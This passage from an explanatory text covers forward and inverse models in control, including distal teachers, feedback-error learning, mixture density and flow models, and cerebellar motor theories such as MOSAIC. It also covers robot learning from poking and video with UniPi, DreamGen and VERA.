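The program must freeze the forward model during the second stage. Otherwise, training could reduce the error by changing the forward model until it predicts success for every action.

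Vijayakumar distinguishes between training the inverse model on the error in the real outcome and training it on the error in the predicted outcome. If the program carries out each action and measures the real outcome, the forward model only has to give roughly the right direction for the correction. Using the predicted outcome makes training easier because the robot doesn't have to move, but the inverse model then picks up any bias in the forward model. If the forward model predicts that the hand will land 5 cm to the left of where it really does, the inverse model will learn to reach 5 cm too far to the right.

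The designer can also add a penalty that favours a particular solution. Vijayakumar's example penalises the squared size of the action. This would not separate the two arm postures, because their angles are the same size, but a penalty on distance from a preferred posture would. The weight on the penalty has to be small, because otherwise the inverse model will learn actions that reduce the penalty but miss the target.

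In *Learning to Control an Unstable System with Forward Modeling*, Jordan and Jacobs extended the method to a cart balancing a pole, where the only feedback was a signal that the pole had fallen or the cart had reached the end of its track. Their forward model predicted the reciprocal of the time until failure, and training adjusted the controller to lower this prediction. The controller learned to balance the pole in 18 of 20 runs.

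The controller chose each action from the state, so this forward model could have predicted failure accurately from the state alone and ignored the action. Its gradient would then have contained no information about which action to take, and it could not have been used to train the controller. Jordan and Jacobs reduced this risk by using a higher learning rate for the connections from the action. The time until failure also depends on the controller, so they had to keep retraining the forward model as the controller improved.

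### Using a feedback controller's command as the error

Kawato's feedback-error learning replaces the learned forward model with a feedback controller, which compares the desired movement with the actual one and issues a corrective command. In a simple controller, this command is proportional to the errors in position, velocity and acceleration. The inverse model computes its own command in advance from the desired movement. The robot carries out the sum of the two commands, and the feedback command also serves as the error signal that trains the inverse model.

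Suppose a joint needs a torque of 10 units to hold a raised arm still, and the feedback controller supplies 2 units for every degree that the arm sags. An untrained inverse model supplies nothing, so the arm sags by 5 degrees before the feedback reaches 10 units. This feedback command serves as the training error, indicating that the inverse model's output was about 10 units too low. If training raises the output to 5, the feedback supplies the other 5, and the arm sags by 2.5 degrees. Training continues until the inverse model supplies the full torque and the feedback command is close to zero.

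The feedback controller converts an error in movement into an error in command, as the forward model does for a distal teacher. Kawato shows that the controller works as a rough linear approximation to the inverse model. The approximation can be inaccurate as long as its corrections point in the right direction. He also proves that, under two assumptions he considers reasonable, the inverse model's parameters and the resulting movement both converge to the correct ones.

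This method avoids averaging because the feedback controller issues one command even when many would work. On the two-joint arm, the controller makes small corrections from the current posture, so an arm with its elbow up tends to keep it up. Kawato reports that the method succeeded on an industrial arm with an extra joint and on an arm driven by opposing pairs of air-filled rubber muscles, but he acknowledges that designing a suitable feedback controller for such robots is not trivial. He proposed the method as a model of the cerebellum, and Wolpert, Miall and Kawato later reviewed evidence for inverse models there.

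### Predicting a distribution over actions

An inverse model can also keep the alternatives separate by predicting a probability for each. The simplest way is to divide the actions into bins and train the network as a classifier, an approach used for one robot that learned by poking objects. For the arm, the network would give about half the probability to each of the bins around (45°, −90°) and (−45°, 90°).

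The bins must cover combinations of joint angles. If the network predicts the shoulder and elbow separately, half of the samples will combine the shoulder angle of one solution with the elbow angle of the other. One such combination, (45°, 90°), puts the hand at (0, 1.414), which misses the target by 2. Bins of 10 degrees give 1,296 combinations for two joints that turn through a full circle, but about 78 billion for seven. A network can avoid this growth by predicting the joints one after another, with each prediction depending on the angles already chosen.

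Bishop's mixture density network outputs the centres, widths and weights of several bell-shaped distributions, so it needs no bins. It is trained with the same −log p loss as a forward model that returns a distribution. On the arm with links of 0.8 and 0.2, a mixture of two distributions reduced the typical error from 0.0578 to 0.0053. The program must then choose a single component, because the mean of the whole mixture would again average the different solutions. If it always chooses the most probable component, the choice can switch suddenly as the target moves, and the arm would have to flip its elbow mid-movement.

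A small mixture works well for two separate solutions, but less well for robots with many joints, whose valid postures can form continuous families. *IKFlow* (2021) represents the full set of postures for a target with a normalizing flow, a network that transforms random samples into valid joint angles through a series of reversible steps. *Generalized Inverse Kinematics via Conditional Flow* (Zhang, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2026) uses a related method, flow matching, for robots with several hands and a movable base.

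In the simplest version, the program picks joint angles at random and calculates the hand's position from the robot's known geometry. It then blends the joint angles Y with random noise Z:

X = (1 − s)Z + sY

where s is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives X, s and the hand's position, and learns to predict Y. To generate a posture, the program starts from pure noise, moves part of the way towards the network's prediction, asks for a new prediction, and repeats this for a few steps.

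This avoids averaging even though the loss is still a squared error. At s = 0, the input contains no information about Y, so the best prediction for the two-joint arm is again the straight-arm average. But the program moves only part of the way there, and the new point usually lies nearer to one solution than the other. As s increases, the input contains more information about which solution it could have come from, and the predictions converge on that solution. Different starting noise leads to different postures.

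A single large step from the noise would produce the average of the postures that fit. Zhang and colleagues' one-step version therefore learns from pairs of starting noise and finished posture generated by the multi-step model, so each noise sample has only one correct posture. This version is faster than the multi-step model but less accurate. Across tasks such as lifting an object with two hands, Zhang and colleagues' method found valid postures more often and faster than existing methods.

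Diffusion models also turn noise into an action over several steps. *Improving Diffusion Planners by Self-Supervised Action Gating with Energies* (2026) uses a planning model to propose a sequence of states and a diffusion inverse model to fill in the actions between them. The inverse model takes ten steps to produce each action. *LeFlow* (2026) fills in actions between latent states with an ordinary network trained on squared error. The paper argues that the encoder gives many different images the same code, which makes the action much less ambiguous than it would be from raw pixels.

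That is plausible for short steps between detailed states. If the states before and after a small arm movement include both joint angles, a movement with the elbow up can't be confused with the elbow-down solution. But an encoder cannot remove an ambiguity that exists in the environment, such as the one between "stay" and "right" at the corridor wall.

### When one valid action is enough

The methods need different things and return different answers.

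| Method | Needs | Returns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inverse modelling with squared error | recorded actions and outcomes | average of the actions that fit | the average may not work |
| Distal teacher | a forward model with useful gradients | one action | errors in the forward model can carry over |
| Feedback-error learning | a feedback controller that roughly works | one action | someone must design the controller |
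| Distribution over actions | data that include the alternatives | several actions and their probabilities | the probabilities reflect the behaviour policy |

For control, one valid action is often enough. A robot that has to touch a button can use either elbow position, so a distal teacher or feedback-error learning may be all it needs. A distribution over actions is useful when the robot might have to reject some of them, for example if a shelf blocks the raised elbow. But the most probable action can be a poor choice, like the hurried step on the slippery floor, so it helps to test the candidates in a forward model first.

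*Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, adds that actions with the same endpoint can differ in contact force or pass through unsafe states. Two pushes can leave a box in the same place even if one presses much harder. A designer who trains a model only on endpoints can't teach it to choose the gentler push.

Labelling has a stricter requirement, because the label should be the action that somebody actually took. Suppose a video shows only the hand of the two-joint arm, and the operator used each elbow position half the time. An inverse model trained with a distal teacher to use the elbow-up posture would label half of the reaches wrongly, and a squared-error model would label all of them wrongly. A model that learned the correct distribution over actions would at least show that the hand's position does not determine which action was taken.

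More evidence, such as a view of the elbow or a longer stretch of video, may show which action was taken. *MultiWorld* (2026) trains a bidirectional inverse model to infer actions from video sequences and uses it to test whether generated videos follow the commands given to the generator. For continuous actions, its score is based on squared error, which is appropriate when each movement has one matching action. When several actions match, the score penalises valid alternatives, and the average of the matching actions can score better than any one of them.

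Chu and colleagues are also concerned that an inverse model is least reliable on unusual transitions at the edge of its training data, where correct labels matter most for a world model. A forward model trained on the inferred actions would then learn the wrong consequences for rare events.

### Why random actions seldom reach the goal

All these methods also need data near the outcomes someone will later request. If both joints of the arm take random angles from a full circle, only about one posture in 2,500 puts the hand within 0.05 of the target at (1.414, 0). Arms with more links reach distant targets much less often. In a chain of 25 links with random directions, the hand typically ends up about five link lengths from the base, because most of the links cancel out. A target 20 link lengths away would almost never appear in the data.

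Zhang and colleagues can generate as many examples as they need because they know the robot's geometry. For cluttered scenes, they use a numerical solver to find suitable postures and then check each one for collisions. This approach does not work when the outcome depends on unknown friction or on how an object moves when the robot pushes it.

A robot can instead use its partly trained inverse model to choose what to try next. It picks a goal, carries out the action the model outputs, and adds the result to its data. Vijayakumar warns that this can leave the robot stuck with irrelevant data. Given the target (1.414, 0), the averaging model outputs a straight arm, and the hand goes to (2, 0). This adds a correct example of reaching (2, 0) but no information about how to reach (1.414, 0), so the next attempt can fail in the same way.

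With enough variation in the attempts, exploring by choosing goals can still work much better than random movement. *Active Learning of Inverse Models with Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration in Robots* (2013) compared the two on an arm with many more joints than it needed. Robots that chose goals learned faster and reached the 100 test goals more accurately than robots that chose joint movements. When goals were random, the robot kept practising in areas it could already reach well, so choosing goals adaptively produced more useful data.

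*From exploration to control* (2019) notes that this approach, known as goal babbling, requires an inverse model from the start, although a randomly initialised one will do. It also produces only one action for each goal. If an obstacle later blocks that action, the robot has not learned an alternative, even if it tried one during exploration.

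## Forward and inverse models in human and animal movement

Kawato's model of the cerebellum is part of a wider theory of how people and animals move. In this theory, the brain uses an inverse model to issue each command and a forward model to predict the result before sensory feedback arrives.

### Why feedback alone is too slow

Wolpert, Miall and Kawato, in *Internal models in the cerebellum*, argue that feedback alone cannot steer fast, coordinated arm movements. Biological feedback loops are slow and have low gain, so they correct a given error only weakly.

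Delay itself is a reason to keep the gain low. Suppose a hand has to move 10 cm, and every 50 milliseconds a controller moves it by half the apparent remaining distance, a gain of 0.5. With immediate vision, the hand would reach 5 cm, then 7.5, then 8.75. If vision is delayed by 150 milliseconds, the hand reaches the target after two steps, but the controller still receives the starting position. It therefore adds two more 5 cm steps, which carry the hand to 20 cm. Lowering the gain to 0.1 prevents the overshoot, but the hand is still about 2 cm short after half a second.

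An inverse model avoids the wait by calculating the command in advance from the desired movement. In some versions of a rival explanation, the equilibrium-point hypothesis, the brain only sets a new resting position for the arm, and the spring-like muscles and reflexes pull the arm there without the brain calculating any forces. This works well only if the arm is stiff. Gomi and Kawato measured low stiffness in people's arms during well-practised reaches, which Wolpert and colleagues take as evidence that such movements need an inverse model. This evidence is indirect because it weakens one alternative but doesn't show the inverse model itself.

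The command may still be wrong, for example because the arm is tired or the object is heavier than it looks. A forward model can help the brain keep track of the movement before sensory feedback arrives. It predicts the arm's next state from an estimate of the current state and a copy of the outgoing command, known as an efference copy. A second forward model can convert the predicted state into the expected signals from the muscles, joints and skin. In principle, these predictions are ready almost as soon as the command leaves the brain.

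### The Smith predictor

The Smith predictor is an engineering design for controlling systems with long delays, and Wolpert and colleagues suggest that the cerebellum may work the same way. The design has two forward models. One predicts the current state, which the controller uses in place of the delayed feedback. The other delays each prediction by the time the feedback takes to arrive, so that the prediction and the feedback can be compared for the same moment.

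In the example above, the controller now moves the hand by half of the *predicted* remaining distance. The predicted positions are 5, 7.5, 8.75 and 9.375 cm. If the forward model is accurate, the hand follows them without overshooting.

Suppose instead that the hand is holding a weight and moves only 80% as far as predicted. After the first step it is at 4 cm rather than 5 cm, but this feedback does not reach the controller until the fourth step, when the current prediction is 9.375 cm. The Smith predictor compares the 4 cm with its stored prediction of 5 cm for the first step, which gives an error of 1 cm. Comparing it with the current prediction would give an error of more than 5 cm, most of which comes from the delay. The predictor then subtracts the 1 cm from the current prediction to get 8.375 cm. The hand is actually at 7.5 cm, so the estimate has improved, and later feedback will improve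 it further.

The controller in this example issued commands of 5, 2.5 and 1.25 cm before any feedback arrived, and an inverse model could have issued the same ones. Wolpert and colleagues point out that a forward model inside a fast internal loop can therefore act as an inverse model, which makes the two hard to tell apart from behaviour alone.

Critics objected that the brain would have to train both forward models, one of the arm and one of the feedback delay, from one error signal. If feedback differs from the stored prediction, the arm may have moved unexpectedly, or the feedback may have taken longer than usual. Wolpert and colleagues replied that training can be stable if the model of the delay learns much more slowly than the model of the arm. Miall and Foulkes found such a difference in learning speed in people tracking a target by hand. Adapting to an extra delay of 200 or 300 milliseconds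 took several hours, much longer than adapting to a change in the task's dynamics.

### Evidence from the cerebellum

The most detailed evidence for an inverse model comes from ocular following, in which a monkey's eyes track the movement of a large visual scene. Researchers recorded from Purkinje cells, which provide the only output of the cerebellar cortex, in a small region called the ventral paraflocculus. The cells' ordinary electrical pulses, or simple spikes, rose and fell in complicated patterns. A short formula reproduced these patterns quite accurately:

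firing rate ≈ m × acceleration + b × velocity + k × position

The formula uses the eye's acceleration, velocity and position 10 milliseconds after the spikes, to allow for the time the signal takes to travel. It has the same form as the inverse dynamics equation for the force needed to move a mass attached to a spring and a damper.

According to Wolpert and colleagues, the formula fitted most of the cells across a wide range of visual stimuli. A good fit alone is weak evidence, because a cell that relayed a finished command would fit just as well. But the researchers also tested cells in two areas that supply the region's visual input. The formula generally fitted these cells poorly. Even where it fitted well, the ratio of b to m was lower than in the Purkinje cells, whose ratio was close to that of the neurons driving the eye muscles. This suggests that the conversion from visual motion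 to motor command happens mainly in the cerebellar region.

Feedback-error learning also requires an error signal in the form of a motor command. The proposed source is the climbing fibres. They trigger a second type of pulse in Purkinje cells, called the complex spike. These spikes occur only once or twice a second, apparently too rarely to represent a fast movement. But researchers who combined many trials found that the probability of a complex spike changed rapidly during the movement, in roughly the opposite pattern to the simple spikes. A slow learning process could average this signal over many movements. Wolpert and colleagues believe that the same principle applies throughout the cerebellum because its circuitry is so uniform, but they acknowledge that the direct support came from one small region and one type of eye movement.

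The evidence for a forward model was weaker, and they wrote in 1998 that direct evidence was not yet available. They were testing the idea with a task in which a cursor moved in a different direction from the hand. A cell that follows the hand's direction may encode the motor command, while one that follows the cursor is more likely to encode the visual result. In preliminary recordings, a significant proportion of direction-sensitive cells followed the cursor more closely. Increases in simple spikes also tended to precede complex spikes by about 150 milliseconds, which matched how far ahead the brain had to predict in the task. This would be expected if the complex spikes were correcting an earlier prediction.

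### How MOSAIC chooses between controllers

A person who picks up a can may find it full or empty, and each case requires a different motor command. A single inverse model would need to cover every object or relearn whenever the object changed. Wolpert and Kawato (1998), in *Multiple paired forward and inverse models for motor control*, proposed instead that the brain has many modules, each with one forward and one inverse model. They later called the design MOSAIC, short for "modular selection and identification for control".

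Choosing the right module is difficult. If the can rises too fast, the active inverse model is unsuitable, but the error does not show which of the others would do better, because none of them has been tried. The forward models, however, can all be tested at once on the command the arm carried out. Each predicts the result, and the most accurate prediction indicates which module suits the object.

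Let eᵢ be the prediction error of forward model i. The soft-max rule gives its module a share of control, which Wolpert and Kawato call its responsibility:

shareᵢ = exp(−eᵢ²/σ²) / Σ exp(−eⱼ²/σ²)

The sum covers all the modules, so the shares add up to 1. The scale σ determines how strongly the rule favours the best predictor. Suppose the empty-can model has an error of 0.5, the full-can model has an error of 1.5, and σ is 1. The two exponentials are 0.779 and 0.105, which gives shares of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the empty-can inverse model outputs a force of 4 newtons and the full-can inverse model outputs 10, the combined command is 0.88 × 4 + 0.12 × 10, or about 4.7 newtons.

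MOSAIC uses prediction error to identify the context. A large error is a reason to change the forward model in the training methods described earlier, but in MOSAIC it may only mean that the person has picked up a different object, in which case the model of the first object should stay as it is. MOSAIC limits changes to that model by scaling how much each model learns by its share. In the example, the empty-can model receives a training signal of 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.44 and the full-can model receives 0.12 × 1.5 = 0.18, so the full-can model changes less although its error is three times as large.

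But the shares are only relative. Errors of 10 and 10.1 would also give about 0.88 and 0.12, because the squared errors again differ by about 2. A person who read only the shares could conclude that the system had recognised an empty can, when the prediction errors would show that neither model came close to predicting the movement.

Prediction errors are available only after a movement begins, so each module also has a responsibility predictor that estimates its share in advance from cues such as the object's appearance. The system multiplies this estimate by the module's exponential and rescales the results to add up to 1, as in Bayes' rule. If the can looks full, the initial shares might be 0.9 for the full-can module and 0.1 for the empty-can module. With errors of 1.5 and 0.5, the full-can module's share falls to 0.55. If its error grows to 2, the empty-can module's share rises to 0.83.

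Haruno, Wolpert and Kawato (2001), in *MOSAIC Model for Sensorimotor Learning and Control*, tested the design on a simulated hand that followed a set path while the object it held changed every five seconds. The three objects had masses of 1, 5 and 8 kg and also differed in damping and stiffness. The modules began with random settings, and after 200 trials each had specialised in one object. Because the models were linear networks, the researchers could use each model's weights to calculate the mass it had learned. The forward models gave 1.00, 5.01 and 8.00 kg, and the inverse models gave 1.07, 5.01 and 7.87 kg. Haruno and colleagues attribute the inverse models' larger errors to their dependence on how the forward models switch between modules.

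They also trained the responsibility predictors to associate each object with a shape, then gave the heavy object the light object's shape. The system selected the light object's module before the movement and switched to the correct one soon after the movement began. In another test, a system with four trained modules handled an unfamiliar object that behaved like a mixture of the four known objects in proportions of 0.15, 0.20, 0.35 and 0.30. The modules' average shares of responsibility during the movement were 0.14, 0.25, 0.33 and 0.28, and control was about as accurate as with a familiar object. Control would probably have been less accurate with objects outside the range of the known ones.

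Human experiments offer some support for this blending. Haruno and colleagues describe a study by Vetter and Wolpert in which people learned to point with both normal and rotated visual feedback. When brief glimpses of the hand left it unclear which kind of feedback applied, people aimed between the two learned directions instead of committing to the more likely one. This supports the idea that the brain weighs contexts by probability, but a single controller given an estimate of the context could behave the same way.

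### Prediction can improve without control

MOSAIC implies that people should learn to predict the effects of a new object or tool before they learn to control it. *Asymmetrical Relationship between Prediction and Control during Visuomotor Adaptation* (Mathew, Bernier and Danion, 2018) describes an earlier experiment in which people holding an object with unusual dynamics learned to adjust their grip in anticipation of its pull before they could move it accurately.

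Mathew and colleagues then tested whether learning to predict helps people control. Their 24 participants used a joystick whose effect on the screen was rotated by 90 degrees. In the hand-tracking task, they steered a cursor to follow a moving target. In the eye-tracking task, they moved a dot at random and tried to keep their eyes on it, which required them to predict where their hand would send it. Each participant did 40 ten-second trials of both tasks with the rotation. Half began with hand tracking and half with eye tracking.

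The rotation initially increased the hand-tracking error by 345% and the eye-tracking error by 50%. Eye tracking returned to normal by about the tenth trial, while hand tracking had not recovered after forty. The two speeds are hard to compare because the rotation disrupted hand tracking much more, so the transfer between tasks is more informative. Participants who had already adapted with their hands did much better at eye tracking, but those who had adapted with their eyes learned hand tracking no faster than beginners.

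This result is evidence against the view that a better forward model automatically produces a better controller. The dot had no target to reach in the eye-tracking task, so participants had no reason to improve their control, and their inverse models may have had no error to learn from. But if the brain trained its inverse model through the forward model, as in distal teacher learning, participants with an accurate forward model should have had an advantage once hand tracking began. Mathew and colleagues conclude that separate neural processes handle prediction and control, and that the demands of the task determine which of them the brain updates.

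### What adapts under mirror reversal?

Researchers also disagree about how people correct their reaches after an error. The prevailing account is that the brain updates a forward model and uses it to plan the next movement. Alternatively, the brain may use the error to adjust the policy directly, without planning through a forward model. Researchers often call this policy an inverse model, as Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2020) note in *Implicit adaptation is driven by direct policy updates rather than forward-model-based learning*. The name fits when the policy receives a target as well as the current state, since it then outputs the action meant to reach that target.

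The two accounts make nearly the same predictions for most experiments. If the screen shows every reach 30 degrees too far to the right, both predict that the person will aim further left. Their predictions differ when the display is mirror-reversed. Suppose the hand lands 2 cm left of the target but the cursor appears 2 cm to the right. A policy that corrects a fifth of the visible error will move the next reach 0.4 cm further left, so the error grows to 2.4 cm. If nothing else changed, it would exceed 12 cm after ten corrections. A forward model could instead learn that leftward reaches now move the cursor to the right, and planning with it would then reduce the error.

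In *Did We Get Sensorimotor Adaptation Wrong?*, Hadjiosif, Krakauer and Haith (2021) tested whether implicit adaptation, the part of learning that does not depend on a deliberate strategy, updates the policy directly or works through a forward model. In three experiments with a total of 47 participants, implicit adaptation made errors larger under mirror-reversed feedback. Its pattern over time and across targets was consistent with direct policy updating but not with learning through a forward model. They accept that the brain has adaptive forward models and uses them to track the state of the body, but they dispute that people use them to plan movements.

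The brain may already have the signal it needs for direct updating. *A neural implementation model of feedback-based motor learning* (2025) describes how people can correct a reach mid-movement on the first trial with distorted feedback. Feedback-error learning uses this kind of correction to adjust the next command.

Reinforcement learning algorithms behave differently from people. *What deep reinforcement learning tells us about human motor learning and vice-versa* (Garibbo, Ludwig and colleagues, 2022) tested three types of algorithm on a mirror-reversal task, and all three kept improving after the reversal. The reversal made no difference to two of them, which learn only from actions and rewards, because a cursor 2 cm to the right of the target earns the same reward as one 2 cm to the left. The third learns a forward model and adjusts its policy to improve the predicted outcome. Its model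 still placed the hand on the true side of the target, so the corrections went in the right direction.

Garibbo and colleagues then built an algorithm that got worse, as people do. Like a distal teacher trained on real outcomes, it combines the observed error with the forward model's estimate of how the outcome changes with the action. In the example, the observed position is 2 cm to the right, and the forward model still predicts that a more leftward action moves the cursor left, so the algorithm reaches further left. The ordinary model-based algorithm instead uses the predicted position, 2 cm to the left, and corrects to the right.

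Errors that grow under mirror reversal therefore count against a forward model that quickly learns the reversal, but they do not by themselves exclude forward models altogether. To match the human results, Garibbo and colleagues had to make their forward model learn much more slowly. They also limited the effect of large errors, because people's performance first worsens and then levels off. A forward model that barely changes is hard to distinguish from a fixed rule that moves the hand left whenever the cursor is too far right, and such a rule is a direct policy update.

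People can revise the rule with practice. In *Learning course adjustments during arm movements with reversed sensitivity derivatives* (2010), participants trained with reversed feedback and then had to adjust their reach when the target jumped. Many of their movements showed no initial turn in the wrong direction. People also learn to draw while looking in a mirror, and dentists learn to drill teeth that way. Direct updating with a fixed rule may explain the early, implicit response to a reversal, but it can't explain this later skill.

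### Does the brain contain internal models?

The disagreement is partly about what counts as an internal model. Wolpert and Kawato write that even a feedback controller with no explicit inverse model can be thought of as constructing one implicitly. Under this broad definition, any controller that gets a hand to its target has an inverse model, so no experiment could show that the brain lacks one. A critic could fairly object that the model exists only in the theorist's description. For example, both models in a Smith predictor are forward models, but it produces the commands an inverse model would.

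The best way to test whether prediction is separate from control is to look for knowledge that a person has but does not use for control. After the eye-tracking task, participants in Mathew and colleagues' study could anticipate where the rotated joystick would send the dot, yet they steered no better than beginners, so their ability to predict must have been separate from their ability to steer.

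Participants may still have learned to link each arm command directly to an eye movement, without predicting the dot's position. Hand tracking improved eye tracking, which seems to favour a shared prediction, but participants were free to watch the cursor while they steered, so they may have been practising the direct link then too. A stronger test would be whether people could use what they had learned in a task that involved neither tracking the dot with their eyes nor steering it, such as pointing to where it would end up.

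## Forward and inverse models in robotic manipulation and learning from video

Engineers know the mass and length of every link in a robot arm, so they can often calculate its inverse model instead of learning it from data. The calculation becomes unreliable when the arm touches objects whose weight, shape and friction nobody has measured, so robots that handle objects often rely on learned models. Many recent systems learn from video, which shows how things move but rarely records the commands that moved them.

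### The torque equation and its learned correction

For an arm with rigid links, the engineer's inverse dynamics equation is

τ = M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇)q̇ + g(q)

where q stands for the joint angles, q̇ for their velocities, q̈ for the desired accelerations and τ for the torques that the motors must supply. The first term is the torque needed to accelerate the links. The second covers the forces that moving links exert on one another, and the third supports the arm against gravity.

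Suppose an arm has one joint and a light link 0.5 metres long, with a 2 kg weight at the end. When the link is horizontal, the joint must supply a torque of 2 × 9.81 × 0.5 = 9.81 newton-metres to hold the weight against gravity. The inertia is 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 kg m², so accelerating the link upwards at 4 radians per second squared takes another 2 newton-metres, for a total of 11.81. An inverse model calculates this torque from the desired acceleration. Because no other torque gives that acceleration, the inverse model here does not depend on a behaviour policy.

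Friction makes the required torque somewhat less certain. It opposes the motion, so it changes sign when the joint reverses, and it varies with speed, temperature and wear. It can also allow several torques to produce the same motion. If friction can resist up to 1 newton-metre before the joint slips, the horizontal arm stays still at any torque between 8.81 and 10.81 newton-metres.

Contact causes a larger error. If the hand presses down on a table with 10 newtons of force, the table pushes back and carries part of the weight. The motor then supplies only 9.81 − 10 × 0.5 = 4.81 newton-metres, although the angle, velocity and acceleration are the same as for an arm held still in the air. The equation needs the contact force as an extra term, and that force can appear or vanish within milliseconds.

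A common remedy is to keep the equation and train a network to predict its error. If the arm actually needed 12.6 newton-metres for the upward acceleration, the network's target is 12.6 − 11.81 = 0.79. The network doesn't have to relearn gravity and inertia, so it needs less data than one that predicts the whole torque. Its correction is reliable only for movements like those in its training data. It also can't distinguish a hand pressing on a table from one held still in the air without further input, such as a force sensor reading.

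### Learning by poking

Even a perfect model of the arm cannot predict how a bottle will move when a finger pushes it, because that also depends on the bottle's shape, the friction beneath it and the point of contact. In *Learning to Poke by Poking*, Agrawal, Nair and colleagues (2016) had a robot learn these effects from camera images. The robot poked 16 objects more than 100,000 times over more than 400 hours, with one to three objects on the table at a time. It used a depth camera to choose random points on the objects, since most fully random pokes would have missed them. It then picked a random direction and length, moved its finger through the point, and recorded an image before and after.

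A shared encoder turned both images into features. From the two sets of features, an inverse model predicted the poke. A forward model used the first set and the poke to predict the second set. To avoid averaging different pokes that could have had the same effect, the inverse model chose among bins: a 20 × 20 grid for the position, 36 bins for the angle and 11 for the length, one of which meant "no poke". The training loss was

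joint loss = inverse loss + 0.1 × forward loss

The inverse loss was the negative log probability, summed over position, angle and length, and it also kept the encoder from collapsing. The forward loss was the absolute difference between the predicted and actual features.

To test the robot, the researchers gave it an image of the desired arrangement. The inverse model took this image and the current view as input and output a poke, which the robot carried out. This repeated until the model output "no poke" or the robot had made ten pokes. The robot moved both familiar objects and a new one, a red cup, much farther than any single poke in training had moved an object.

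No single poke could have produced these distant goals, so the inverse model had no correct action to predict, as with the robot asked to go from cell 2 to cell 5 in one step. Its predictions were still useful because a poke toward a distant goal usually brings the object closer. This approach failed when an obstacle was in the way, because the robot pushed the obstacle along with the object instead of going around it.

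Agrawal and colleagues also trained an inverse model without the forward loss. On the real robot, the joint model did better at moving objects to distant goals. In a simulation with one red rectangle, the joint model got closer to the goal in fewer pokes when each model was trained on 10,000 or 20,000 examples. With 100,000 examples, the two performed about equally. The researchers concluded that the forward loss regularises the features, which matters most when data are scarce.

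They also compared the learned models with a simple "blob" program, which located the object in both images and poked it along the line between the two positions, without using its shape. When the robot had one poke to reach a nearby goal, both learned models turned the object closer to the correct angle than the program did, which suggests that they had learned something about geometry. Over long distances, the joint model and the program reached the right place about equally well. Inaccurate pokes can still get an object there by a zigzag route, so success at this task is weak evidence that a model has learned how objects respond to pushing.

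The robot did not use its forward model to choose pokes, although Agrawal and colleagues suggested this as a next step. A forward model could have predicted that a direct push would move the obstacle too.

### Imagining a video, then inferring the actions

Newer systems break a long movement into short steps instead of inferring one action for the whole distance. A video model receives the current image and an instruction, such as "put the red block in the bowl", and generates frames of the task being done. An inverse model then infers the command that would lead from each frame to the next. If the video shows an object going around an obstacle, each command only has to produce a small part of the route.

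The video model predicts what a robot carrying out an instruction would probably do. Researchers often call it a forward dynamics model, but its input is an instruction rather than an action, and its prediction is much like the p(s'|s) in the identity that links forward and inverse models. A person can therefore watch the plan before the robot moves, but can't use the model to see what would happen if the robot took a different action.

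*Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023) introduced UniPi, an early system of this kind. In one simulated task, an arm had to put a white block in a bowl to colour it, then place it in a specified position relative to another block. With instructions that were not in the training data, UniPi succeeded 46.1% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the best alternative tested. The video model needed the current image as an input during training. Without that and two later refinements, the success rate on familiar instructions of this type was 12.4%, compared with 53.2% for the full system.

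UniPi generated a video, inferred all the actions from it and carried them out without observing the scene again, so it couldn't correct errors during the movement. It worked this way because generating a realistic video could take a minute. UniPi also generated videos of real kitchens and other scenes, and a classifier judged 77.1% of them successful based on their last frame. No robot carried out these plans, so the figure measures whether the videos appeared to show success.

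Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, moved the slow video generation out of the robot's control loop. They trained a video model on recordings of a particular robot, generated videos of it doing new tasks, and used an inverse model to label the frames with actions. They then trained an ordinary policy on the labelled videos. The trained policy ran without the video model or the inverse model.

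The researchers had 2,884 recordings of people remotely controlling their humanoid robot, all of it picking things up and putting them down. The video model could also generate the robot watering flowers or using a vacuum cleaner, probably because it had first learned from a wide range of internet video. Training on 50 generated examples of each of 14 new behaviours raised the policy's average success rate from 11.2% to 43.2%. The 11.2% includes partial credit, such as for picking up a bottle without pouring from it. In places where the robot had never collected data, the average rose from 0% to 28.5%. The method needs a lot of computing power. Generating 240,000 examples for one simulated benchmark took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors.

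### A more reliable step from video to action

A good video is of little use if the inverse model infers the wrong actions from it. *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes VERA, a system that replaces the usual inverse network with one based on a Jacobian, a table of how much each command moves each visible point. A forward model supplies the same kind of quantity, ∂z/∂a, to a distal teacher.

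For example, suppose that turning a robot's wrist by one degree moves a point on its fingertip by 4 pixels and a point nearer the wrist by 2 pixels. Two generated frames show the points moving by 8 and 4.2 pixels. The fingertip implies a turn of 2 degrees and the other point implies 2.1. The turn that minimises the total squared error is

(4 × 8 + 2 × 4.2) / (4² + 2²) = 2.02 degrees

VERA does this for every pixel and all the robot's joints at once. A network predicts the Jacobian from an image, and a separate program estimates how the pixels move between frames. When several commands would fit, a small penalty on command size favors smaller ones. The network mainly learns how commands move pixels, so it can train on recordings of the robot moving without a task. After carrying out the first few actions, VERA generates a new video from new camera images, so errors don't build up over the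 whole task.

The researchers compared this design with a direct inverse network modelled on UniPi's, using the same video model for both. In simulation, VERA succeeded in 94.0% of attempts with a robot arm and 70.0% of attempts to turn a cube in a 16-joint hand, while the direct network never succeeded at either. On a simpler task, pushing a shape across a table, VERA scored 92.5% and the direct network 74.4%. The difference was largest for robots with many joints, where a direct network has more combinations of commands to learn.

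Some of the improvement may come from giving the system pixel movements rather than raw images. On recorded movements of the simulated arm, a direct network that also received the pixel movements had a mean squared action error of 0.09, compared with 0.19 for the Jacobian model and 0.38 for the direct network without them. The Jacobian model had the lowest error on the other three robots in the comparison.

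VERA was less dominant on a real arm. On basic instructions to push or pick up an object, it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 90% for DreamZero, a world-action model (a single system that predicts both future images and actions), and 30% for π0.5, a vision-language-action model. VERA did better than both on harder instructions, such as pressing the button that matched the colour of a wrench.

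The videos helped the researchers find the causes of these failures, which success rates alone would not have distinguished. When VERA failed at a basic task, the fault was usually in turning the video into commands, because the predicted video showed the task completed correctly. In another test, a wall hid a button from two of the three cameras. DreamZero's predicted video never showed the robot finding and pressing the button, so the plan was wrong before the robot moved.

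### Training the inverse model on more data

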